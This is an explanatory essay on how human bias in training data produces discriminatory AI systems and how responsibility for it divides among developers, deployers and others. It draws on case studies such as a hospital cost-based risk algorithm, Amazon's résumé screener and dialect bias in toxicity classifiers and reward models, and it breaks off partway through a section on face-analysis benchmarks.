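# Human bias in training data and developers' responsibility for discriminatory AI

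## What bias in training data means, and what responsibility for it means

Machine learning builds software from examples. To predict which loans are risky, for instance, a developer (the organisation that builds or trains a system) gives a program thousands of past loans and their outcomes, and the program finds a rule that fits them, so the developer doesn't have to write one. These examples are the training data. People made nearly all of the records in it, so the records reflect people's prejudices and oversights as well as real inequalities in society, and a rule that fits the records well will tend to reproduce them. Researchers have found this in software for hiring, lending, medicine and policing, and more recently in chatbots and image generators. Public debate often confuses the question of how the bias gets into a system with the question of who should answer for it.

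Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, distinguish three meanings of "bias". The first is a useful tendency, such as autocorrect's preference for "the" over "teh". The second is statistical error. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness and machine learning, give the example of delivery estimates that are always a few hours early, which wrong no particular group. The third is unfair treatment of a group of people, which is the meaning that matters for discrimination.

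Legal rules on bias mainly concern protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. US courts distinguish deliberate disadvantage from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. In Britain, disparate impact is called indirect discrimination, which *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) illustrates with a job advertisement that asks for native English speakers. Bias from training data usually resembles indirect discrimination more than deliberate exclusion, because it can arise without anyone intending it.

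### How a model learns

Each training example has a description, x, and usually a label, y: the answer attached to the example, which the model learns to predict. In a lender's records x might hold income, debts and occupation, and y whether the borrower repaid. The model is a function f that takes x and returns a guess. A loss function J scores how wrong the guess is (in the simplest case, 0 for right and 1 for wrong), and training adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

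average loss = (1/n) × Σ J(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Because the average loss is taken over all examples, it can fall while results for a small group get worse. Suppose 95% of the examples come from one group and 5% from another, and no single rule suits both. The average loss is then 0.95 times the loss in the large group plus 0.05 times the loss in the small one. A change that removes one percentage point of error from the large group lowers the average even if it adds eighteen points to the small group, and a developer who looks only at overall accuracy will see an improvement.

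The formula also compares the model's guess with the recorded label, not with what the label was supposed to record. If the label is wrong in a consistent way, a model that copies the mistake scores better than one that avoids it. The formula doesn't separate knowledge from prejudice either. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan contrast the link between smoking and cancer, which a developer would want a model to learn, with the idea that girls like pink and boys like blue. Both are patterns in the data, and people can tell them apart only by making a social or moral judgment.

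The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages in training chatbots and similar systems. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns general patterns from a vast collection of text or images. Nobody labels the text by hand, because the model learns by predicting the next piece of text, which is already there to check the prediction against. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour with chosen examples and with human or automated ratings that reward some outputs and penalise others. People's judgments therefore enter at both stages, first through the writers of the original text, most of whom did not know they were helping to train a model, and then through the people who choose the examples and set the standards for the ratings.

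### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

A harm of allocation occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a job, a loan or a medical treatment. A harm of representation occurs when it portrays people in a demeaning or stereotyped way, whether or not anyone loses anything tangible. Harini Suresh and John Guttag, computer scientists at MIT, take this distinction from earlier work by Barocas and colleagues. Their paper *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates it with a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records more often beside African American names. The advertisements repeat a stereotype, which is a harm of representation, and they also lead to a harm of allocation if a lender sees them and turns someone down.

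One system can do both. In a simulated recruitment exercise, Bano and Zowghi (2026) had GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot produce 300 candidate profiles for four software engineering jobs, recommend candidates, and draw their preferred ones. Both models favoured male profiles, especially for senior roles, and the pictures skewed towards younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned people. The exercise involved no real applicants, so it shows what such a system could do if an employer used it, but not how often this happens.

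Harms of representation are harder to define and measure. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure (treating a group as if it did not exist), and locates the harm in an output's effect on the world rather than in the output itself. If so, a test of outputs alone measures the likely cause of a harm, not the harm itself. This difficulty may partly explain why research long concentrated on harms of allocation. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that most high-stakes systems made predictions about jobs, credit and housing until systems that generate text and pictures recently changed the balance.

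Some cases fit neither kind neatly. A face analyser that works badly on women may be a worse product for half its users without denying anyone a job or insulting anyone. Shelby and colleagues call this a quality-of-service harm, and their longer list of harms appears in *Back to the Communities* (2025). Allocation and representation are still the more common terms, and poor service often becomes a harm of allocation once something important depends on the product.

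### Six places where harm gets in

Calling data "biased" is too vague to suggest a fix. Suresh and Guttag instead distinguish six sources of harm, listed roughly in the order they arise in a project.

1. Historical bias is bias that accurate data carries because the world it records was unequal. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched the facts and still reinforced a stereotype.
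2. Representation bias arises when the data holds too few examples of a group for the model to learn it well. Even a perfectly proportional sample can have this fault, because a group that makes up 5% of the population supplies only 5% of the examples.
3. Measurement bias arises when a label or feature measures the intended quantity differently for different groups, often because it is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another. If a factory uses recorded errors as its proxy for poor work and watches one team more closely, that team will look worse than it is.
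4. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups for whom the same input means different things. Levels of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose diabetes, differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes.
5. Evaluation bias arises when the test data does not resemble the people on whom the system will be used, or when the measure of success is the wrong one. A model can then fail a group without losing many marks.
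6. Deployment bias arises when people use a model for something other than its intended purpose, as when a court takes a score meant to predict reoffending and uses it to help set the length of a sentence.

Historical, representation and measurement bias come from the data; the rest come from building, testing and using the model. The boundaries between them are not sharp, and one system can have several at once. Suresh and Guttag's revised version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2021), adds a seventh source, learning bias, for modelling choices that widen the gaps between groups. For example, compressing a model to save space tends to sacrifice what it has learned about rare cases.

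Historical bias is the most contentious item on the list. Emory and Grossman hold that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, meaning some departure from reality. The CEO search looks like a counterexample, since its results could match reality exactly. The disagreement matters because a developer who thinks of bias as error will look for a mistake in the data. In such a case there may be no mistake, and the developer would instead have to decide what the system ought to show.

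### Why more data repaired one model and not the other

Suresh and Guttag illustrate the list's practical use with a story about two colleagues. An engineer builds a smile detector and notices that it misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects many more images of women, until both groups are equally represented, and performance on women improves. Her co-worker has a dataset of job candidates rated by people, and his model is much less likely to predict that a woman is suitable. He copies her remedy by collecting many more women's records, but the results don't change.

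The smile detector had representation bias. Its labels were accurate, but it had too few examples. The hiring model had measurement bias. It used human ratings as a proxy for actual qualification, and the raters undervalued women. Every new record was rated by the same process. If raters mark women down by one point out of ten, for example, a hundred records give the model a rough estimate of the deduction and a hundred thousand give it a precise one. More data averages out random error, where raters are too harsh as often as they are too kind, but not an error that is always in the same direction.

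Deleting the candidates' sex from the records would probably not fix the hiring model either. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that other details carry much of the same information, such as the age at which someone began programming, which correlates with gender. Their chapter *Classification* shows how many weak clues, each nearly useless alone, can add up to an accurate guess. A model that gains accuracy by treating women differently can therefore still do so without a column marked "sex". Some of the clues are also relevant to the job, so a developer cannot simply discard them all.

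Suresh and Guttag invented the example of the two colleagues. The 2021 version makes the same point with a detector that misses heart attacks in women instead of a smile detector. Real cases are rarely so clear-cut, but the same reasoning applies wherever labels record human decisions. Before collecting more data, a developer has to ask whether the new labels will be better than the old ones.

### Counting errors

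To find out whether a system treats groups differently, an auditor has to count its mistakes, which can be of more than one kind. In an invented example, a lender made 150 loans, and a model gave each borrower a default risk of either 80% or 10% and flagged those at 80%.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score 80% (flagged) | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Risk score 10% (not flagged) | 10 | 90 | 100 |
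| Total | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the model flags anyway. Here it flags 10 of the 100 borrowers who repaid, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, which here is 10 of the 50 who defaulted, or 20%. A model is calibrated if the outcome occurs at the predicted rate among people given the same risk score. This model is calibrated because 40 of the 50 borrowers scored at 80% defaulted, as did 10 of the 100 scored at 10%. These rates describe groups, so even a calibrated score can't show whether a particular borrower will default.

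A bias audit tests whether a system's errors or decisions differ between groups by counting them the same way for each group and comparing the results. To interpret the results, readers need to know what the audit means by "positive". In lending, it can mean a predicted default, so a false positive can deny a reliable borrower a loan. In hiring, it usually means a suitable candidate, so someone wrongly rejected is a false negative.

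Calculating any of these rates means treating the label as the truth. The co-worker's hiring model could have identical error rates for men and women, measured against the managers' ratings, and still pass over qualified women because the managers had underrated them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan accept this point and conclude that where people cannot agree on an adequate target to predict, the right course may be to stop using this kind of learning for the task.

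### Cause, duty and liability

"Responsible" is about as ambiguous as "bias". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, and three of its senses matter most in disputes about biased AI.

One sense of responsibility is having caused the harm. Porter and colleagues require only that an actor be *a* cause, meaning a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to bring the harm about. In the hiring case, this includes the managers who gave the ratings, the developer who chose those ratings as the label, and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions. It may be accurate to say that the data caused the harm, but all of these actors are still causes too.

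In a second sense, responsibility is a duty to acknowledge the harm and repair it. This duty comes with a role and concerns what should happen next, so it doesn't depend on anyone being found to blame. A developer who could not have foreseen a fault may still be the only party able to fix it. Porter and colleagues add that a fairly assigned duty must be clear, achievable with the powers and support the actor has, and compatible with the actor's other duties. The need for achievability limits the duties an employer can have for a screening tool it rents, since it usually cannot retrain the tool.

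Legal liability, the remaining sense, means being open to punishment or to an order to pay compensation. Causing harm is not enough to make someone liable. In a negligence claim, for example, the claimant must also show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the harm fell within the duty's scope. One party can sometimes be liable for another's wrong, as employers can be for wrongs by their employees. Discrimination law has its own tests for liability.

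Porter and colleagues hold that an actor is morally to blame only if it caused the harm, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of a duty or a standard of care. They exclude the AI system itself on the ground that it cannot choose to act differently. Under these conditions, the date of a bias audit matters because a developer who has read the findings can no longer plead ignorance, though it may still lack a working fix.

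The later sections treat cause, duty and liability separately, because evidence about one can be poor evidence about another. Tracing a disparity to the training data helps explain its cause but does not settle who should repair it. Repairing a product is not an admission of liability, and a company may already be working on a repair while denying liability in court.

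## Labels that record past human decisions

The hiring model in Suresh and Guttag's story failed because its labels were managers' ratings. Many real systems have similar labels because no record contains what the developer wants to predict, for example merit or medical need. Records show what people decided, such as whom a firm hired, or what followed from their decisions, such as how much an insurer spent or whom the police arrested. A model can predict such labels almost perfectly and still discriminate, and accuracy tests that use the same labels won't reveal the discrimination.

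Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra nursing care to its sickest patients, and it uses a model that predicts next year's spending on each patient as a proxy for sickness. Spending is $1,000 per illness in group A and $800 per illness in group B, and the programme takes anyone with predicted costs of $4,000 or more. Suppose also that the model's predictions are exactly right for every patient.

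| Illnesses | Cost in group A | Cost in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3,000 | $2,400 |
| 4 | $4,000 (admitted) | $3,200 |
| 5 | $5,000 (admitted) | $4,000 (admitted) |

A patient in group A qualifies with four illnesses, but a patient in group B needs five. Measured against costs, the model has no false positives or false negatives in either group, and more data on costs could not improve it. The disparity arises even without data on group membership, because last year's bills already reflect the lower spending on group B. Patients in group B with exactly four illnesses lose out, so the size of the harm depends on how many patients are close to the cut-off.

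### Health-care costs as a proxy for illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial program used in American hospitals to pick out patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Researchers outside a company can rarely see more than a program's outputs, but this team also had the inputs, the label and the patients' later medical records, so it could look for the cause of a disparity.

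The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The program scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims. Its inputs did not include race. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically for the care programme. For those between the 55th and 97th percentiles, their own doctor considered whether to enrol them.

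The main test was whether the score was calibrated across race, so that Black and White patients with the same score turned out the same on average:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Here R is the risk score, Y is an outcome, and E[ ] means the average. The result depends on which outcome is used as Y. The program roughly passes when Y is cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But it fails badly when Y is illness, since Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of about 26%. Blood tests and blood pressure readings, which depend less on whether a doctor has recorded a diagnosis, also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White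 patients with the same scores.

Both results can hold because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The difference was $1,801 a year for patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 for those with the same specific conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, citing research on poverty (transport, time off work, child care), mistrust of the health system, and doctors' differing perceptions of Black patients. They also cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when assigned a Black doctor. Nobody has worked out how much of the gap each cause explains, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole $1,801 to prejudice, but the model would have learned the gap whatever its cause.

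To estimate how much the gap mattered, the team simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second figure is the one people usually quote, but the simulation behind it used patients' actual illnesses in the year in question, which no program could know in advance. A further experiment gives a better guide to what a developer could achieve. The team trained three new models on the same kind of inputs, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3% for risk.

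| Label the model learned to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share. The new share was still well below 46.5%, but the effect is large for a decision that a developer might make in an afternoon. The models differed much less in how well they identified expensive or ill patients, so a developer comparing them on accuracy alone would have had little reason to worry about the choice of label.

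There were sensible reasons to use cost as the label. The care programme existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. In an interview for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said cost figures were also practical because they are in many datasets and need no cleaning. The developer, which Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) identified as Optum, repeated the analysis on its own national data and found the same disparity, though it called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". A revised label later removed most of the disparity. The developer therefore helped cause the harm by choosing the label, but the rest of its industry had made the same choice.

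### Amazon's hiring tool

The best-known hiring case is much less well documented. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. From 2014, an Amazon team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, built programs to read job applicants' résumés and score them from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and places and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The training data covered ten years of applications to Amazon, most of them from men.

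By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The system lowered a résumé's score if it contained the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club, or listed a degree from either of two all-female colleges. It also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards the particular terms it had found. According to Dastin's sources, this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't sort candidates in other ways that could prove discriminatory.

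Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, and bias was only one of the reasons. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random, and executives lost hope in it. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The story is good evidence that a model can pick up an applicant's sex from a résumé, but it doesn't establish that any woman was denied a job because of the tool. Amazon's own staff found the bias and tried to fix it, so this isn't a case of a developer ignoring a problem, although the public heard about it only from the press.

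### Why deleting sex or race fails

Amazon's models presumably did not need a field marked "sex", and the health-care program had no field for race. Weak clues elsewhere in the data can substitute for such fields. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) measured the size of this effect using 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each one from 4 to 20. The researchers converted the essays, résumés, transcripts and reference letters into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. They left out gender and other explicit demographic details.

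A simple model could still tell men from women almost perfectly. Its AUC was 99.6%, which means it would rank a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman 99.6% of the time (guessing gives 50%). The researchers then replaced names, pronouns, titles, words like "daughter" and the names of fraternities and sororities in the files. The AUC fell only to 81.3%, because the files still contained many small regularities that nobody would think to delete.

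They also worked out how much of a bias in the labels gets through to the model. They added about b points to every man's score and took about b points from every woman's, so the artificial gap was 2b. They then rewrote each application in a male and a female version and compared the model's predictions for the two. In theory,

bias of the model = baseline bias + 2b × d

where d is how much likelier the applicant looks to be male, judging from the embedding, in the male version than in the female one. If the embedding held no trace of sex, d would be 0 and none of the added bias would get through. They estimated d at 0.91. With b at 1, then, the labels favour men by 2 points and the model passes on about 1.8 of them. When b reached 2.5, the share of women among the top fifth of applicants fell to almost nothing.

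Auditors often test for discrimination by changing the name on an application and seeing whether the score changes, but this test can mislead them when the model reads redacted files. The model always passes, because redaction makes the two versions identical. It can still work out the sex of most real applicants from what is left, and if the labels penalised women, the model can penalise them too.

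Isley and colleagues also question the usual explanation of the Amazon case, that the models copied biased hiring decisions. Their own model was biased against men by about 0.6 points (with a wide margin of error) when they trained it on the officers' real scores, before adding any bias. Yet the officers showed no significant gender gap once the researchers accounted for 396 criteria that mattered in admissions. The likely cause was missing information. If women tend to have more of some quality that officers value, and the embedding captures that quality poorly, the model uses signs of being female as a substitute. A similar effect in the opposite direction could have produced Amazon's penalty on the word "women's" even if its past hiring had been fair. This is only a possibility, because Isley and colleagues had no access to Amazon's data, and Dastin's report doesn't make clear exactly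 what label the models were predicting. The cause matters for the repair, because cleaner labels would not fix a model that lacks relevant information.

Deleting attributes such as gender or race from the data also makes bias harder to measure. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters couldn't take it into account. To check whether the site treated women fairly, Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, had to infer many candidates' gender from their first names. Obermeyer and colleagues could test the health-care program only because the hospital had kept records of patients' race, which the program never used.

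### Annotators' judgments as labels

Some labels, such as costs and hiring decisions, are by-products of other work. Developers pay people to produce others, and those people's judgments enter the data directly. For example, software that detects abusive posts learns from posts that annotators have marked as offensive or harmless. The annotators usually don't know who wrote the posts.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two widely used collections of labelled tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among, but not limited to, Black Americans. The more likely a tweet was to be in the dialect, the more likely annotators were to have called it offensive or abusive (the correlations were 0.42 and 0.35). These correlations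 prove little on their own, because the people who built the smaller collection started by searching for terms from a database of hate speech, so its tweets are not a representative sample of how people write.

A classifier trained on the smaller collection wrongly flagged 46.3% of the tweets in African American English that annotators had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% for white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. These rates are possible together only if annotators had labelled at least seven in eight of the African American English tweets offensive, so a classifier that flagged nearly all of them would usually agree with their labels. Because the 46.3% figure treats those labels as correct, it also leaves out any harmless tweets that annotators had wrongly labelled offensive.

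Sap and colleagues then had new groups of workers rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each group. Without extra information, workers said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the researchers included the likely dialect in the instructions, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same each time, so the labels partly reflected what the annotators knew or assumed. The experiment can't show which set of ratings was correct. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

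Labels depend on annotators' attitudes as well as their knowledge. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, annotators' race made no difference to how they rated the dialect. If that holds more widely, a developer can't assume that recruiting a more racially mixed group of annotators will solve the problem.

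In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of annotated tweets and found the same bias in every classifier.

### Newer toxicity classifiers

The disparity has persisted in the seven years since these findings, although the technology has changed a great deal. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested a widely used open model, toxic-bert, which scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English. This is weaker evidence than Sap and colleagues' error rates, because average scores can reflect differences in what people are saying as well as in dialect.

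Annotators' preferences also enter chatbots through reward models, which learn from people's choices between two possible answers. Developers use these models' scores to steer a chatbot during post-training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on the same questions and answers in mainstream English and in a machine translation into African American Language. When the text was in the dialect, all 17 were worse at picking the answer marked as better in the dataset, by 4 percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model scored a refusal higher than an answer that supplied a PIN when the question, in mainstream English, asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but it reversed that ranking when the same question was in the dialect.

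All 17 models also gave higher scores to the mainstream versions of answers than to those translated into the dialect. But when the researchers used pairs in which people had written both versions, only six models favoured mainstream English, and nine significantly favoured the dialect. The models may have been reacting partly to clumsy translation. The test with human-written texts was also imperfect, because the texts were not answers to anything and the researchers had to score them without a question. I put more weight on the loss of accuracy than on the supposed preference for mainstream English.

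Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in friendship or pride, are a harder test. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, each labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. All eight agreed poorly with the community's majority view, scoring between −0.10 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did worst on the n-word, where the only score above zero was 0.04. One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its makers had designed it mainly for conversations with chatbots. The models were not the latest (they included GPT-4o and Llama 3), and Chance and Chang say their results can't show whether the training data, the annotation or something else caused the poor agreement.

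Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) offer an explanation in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*: moderation systems judge the words in a message, not what the message does. They cite earlier tests in which four systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but got only about 18% to 40% of reclaimed slurs right. They attribute this gap to training data with many examples of friendly swearing but few of friendly slurs. They also argue that English is the best-resourced language in the field, so if systems misread a dialect of English, the cause can't only be a shortage of data and must also involve what systems learn from the data. Two of the three work for an online safety company with an interest in the subject, but their argument fits what Sap and colleagues found when they changed the annotators' instructions.

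The evidence that annotators cause the bias is strongest for older classifiers, whose labels researchers could inspect and collect again. For recent systems, there is good evidence of a disparity but much less evidence of its cause.

### Whether people would do worse

If these models learned their bias from people, getting rid of a model may hand the decision back to the same biased people. Human decision-makers do discriminate. In an experiment that Isley and colleagues describe, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers identical applications under different names. Applications from "Lakisha" and "Jamal" got significantly fewer calls back than those from "Emily" and "Greg".

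Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that audits should always compare an algorithm with human decisions before anyone concludes that it is making things worse. His team had done this in public health, criminal justice and education, and found that the algorithms were biased, but less so than the people. The analyses were unpublished, so it is hard to know how reliable they are, but the demand for a comparison still seems right. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that it matters whether the algorithm is compared with real human decisions or with those of an ideal world without discrimination. An employer deciding whether to buy a screening tool needs a comparison with real decisions, but that comparison is of little use to a rejected applicant who wants to know whether the tool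 treated her fairly.

Kaya and Bogers made the comparison on real vacancies at Jobindex, where recruiters see a list of candidates recommended by an algorithm and can either check it or skip it and search for themselves. The study covered 58,765 jobs over 27 months and divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men. A ratio of 1.0 means equal rates, and 0.8 means that women were selected at 80% of the men's rate.

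| Who selected the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters alone | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the recommendations, then searched | 0.85 |

People did better than the algorithm here, and the two together did best. Caution is warranted because recruiters chose which jobs to use the recommendations for, so the jobs in the last two rows may differ in kind. The ratio also counts every searchable CV, including those of people unsuited to the job, and Kaya works for Jobindex.

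The recruiters also had an advantage. Jobindex hid names, photos and gender from them, but Kaya and Bogers suggest that the algorithm may have learned from decisions made when recruiters could still see names and photos. The company didn't retrain it during the study. If Kaya and Bogers are right, the table compares recruiters working under improved conditions with a model trained on decisions made under the old ones. A disadvantage of learning from past decisions is that when an organisation changes how its staff work, the model stays the same until someone retrains it.

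In the health-care study, by contrast, a model with a better label would have raised the Black share of enrolled patients far more than the doctors' judgment did. Doctors had the final say over many enrolments and could have corrected the program's bias. The patients who actually enrolled were 19.2% Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

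I think the label explains most of the difference between these results. A model trained on people's decisions has no obvious way to be fairer than those people were on average, although it may be more consistent than any one of them. A model trained on something closer to the real goal, such as illness, can improve on their decisions. In hiring, such a label is often unavailable, because an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. The comparisons here also come from only a few settings, and some of the research on bail and lending is more favourable to algorithms.

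Human recruiters and an algorithm can have the same average bias but differ in how often they shut someone out entirely. Recruiters have different prejudices, so an applicant undervalued by one can try another. Suppose ten recruiters each reject a certain applicant half the time, independently of one another. All ten will reject her about once in a thousand tries. If the ten employers instead use one program with the same rule, a rejection from one means a rejection from all ten. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for this pattern in 4 million applications screened by a single vendor's algorithms. They found clear racial disparities. They also found that, among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict.

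## Groups that are scarce or missing in the data

A model trained on correctly labeled data can still work worse for some people than for others, as the smile detector in Suresh and Guttag's story did. Its engineer could fix it only because she noticed the problem. Developers often overlook such problems because the people missing from their training data tend to be missing from their test data too.

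### How a better average can hide worse service

Suppose 90% of a developer's examples come from group A and 10% from group B, and two models are available.

| | Error in group A | Error in group B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2% | 30% | 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8% |
| Model 2 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Training that minimises average error will favour Model 1, which makes 48 mistakes among 1,000 people, while Model 2 makes 50. But 30 of Model 1's mistakes affect the 100 people in group B. If the groups were equal in size, the average error would be 16% for Model 1 and 5% for Model 2. Model 1 has the lower average error only when group A makes up more than about 89% of the examples.

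A perfectly proportional sample doesn't help: if group B makes up 10% of the population, such a sample produces exactly these weights.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, show how the weights act during training, which changes a model in many small steps. Each step combines the changes that would reduce the error in each group:

overall step = Σ (n_g / n) × (step that would reduce the error in group g)

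Here n_g is the number of examples from group g and n is the total. A group that supplies 1% of the examples has 1% of the influence on each step. The paper is about software that marks written answers in Californian science tests, including answers by pupils still learning English. Only 3.76% of those pupils' answers earned a high score, and these made up less than 1% of all the answers. The software therefore learns what a good answer looks like almost entirely from other pupils, and it tends to give English learners too low a mark when they know the science but phrase it differently. A developer who only counted English learners' answers could miss this, because the shortage is in their high-scoring answers.

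A group's low weight in training and its small number of examples are separate problems. In the invented example, the developer could count every mistake on group B nine times to give the two groups equal influence. But if group B had supplied only fifty examples, the model would still have to learn about the group from only those fifty.

### How collection and filtering leave people out

Some groups are scarce in the data because they are small, and others because of how developers collected the data. The standard example of the second is ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures on which researchers trained many image classifiers in the 2010s. About 45% of its pictures came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China, although India and China have over a third of the world's people. Suresh and Guttag cite a 2017 study in which a classifier trained on ImageNet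 did worse on pictures from countries such as India and Pakistan for several categories, including "bridegroom".

Filtering can remove groups that the original data included. Before pretraining a language model, developers clean the text they gathered from the web, which contains a lot of spam, pornography and abuse. One simple method is to discard any page containing a word on a blocklist. This ignores how the word is used, so it can discard health pages and support forums along with pornography.

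In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on C4, a collection of web text that Google built with such a blocklist. They estimated each page's dialect from its vocabulary, though only roughly, because their tool was developed on tweets. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In samples of the removed pages that the researchers read, about a fifth of those mentioning "lesbian" and over a third of those mentioning "gay" contained nothing offensive or sexual. The rest were the kind of material the filter was meant to catch, but the mistakes disproportionately affected particular groups.

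Other filters score pages for "quality" by comparing them with writing that the developer already considers good. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier that favoured text resembling Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card et al., 2022) tested a replica of this filter on American high-school newspapers and found that articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. The scores didn't track how factual a text was, so the filter was partly selecting for social background.

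Both studies concern older collections. Leading developers now publish little about their filters, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the same losses occur in current models. The mechanism still matters because collecting more text doesn't reduce the share that is lost. A developer who gathers twice as much writing in a dialect and applies the same blocklist will lose the same proportion of it.

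### *Gender Shades* and the benchmarks that hid the gap

Developers test models on benchmarks, standard sets of examples that can have the same imbalance as the training data. The best-known demonstration of this problem, called evaluation bias, involves software that guesses whether a face is male or female.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. (Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time.) Existing benchmarks were poorly suited to this test. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark that its makers had designed to be geographically diverse, and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark for guessing age and sex. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women.

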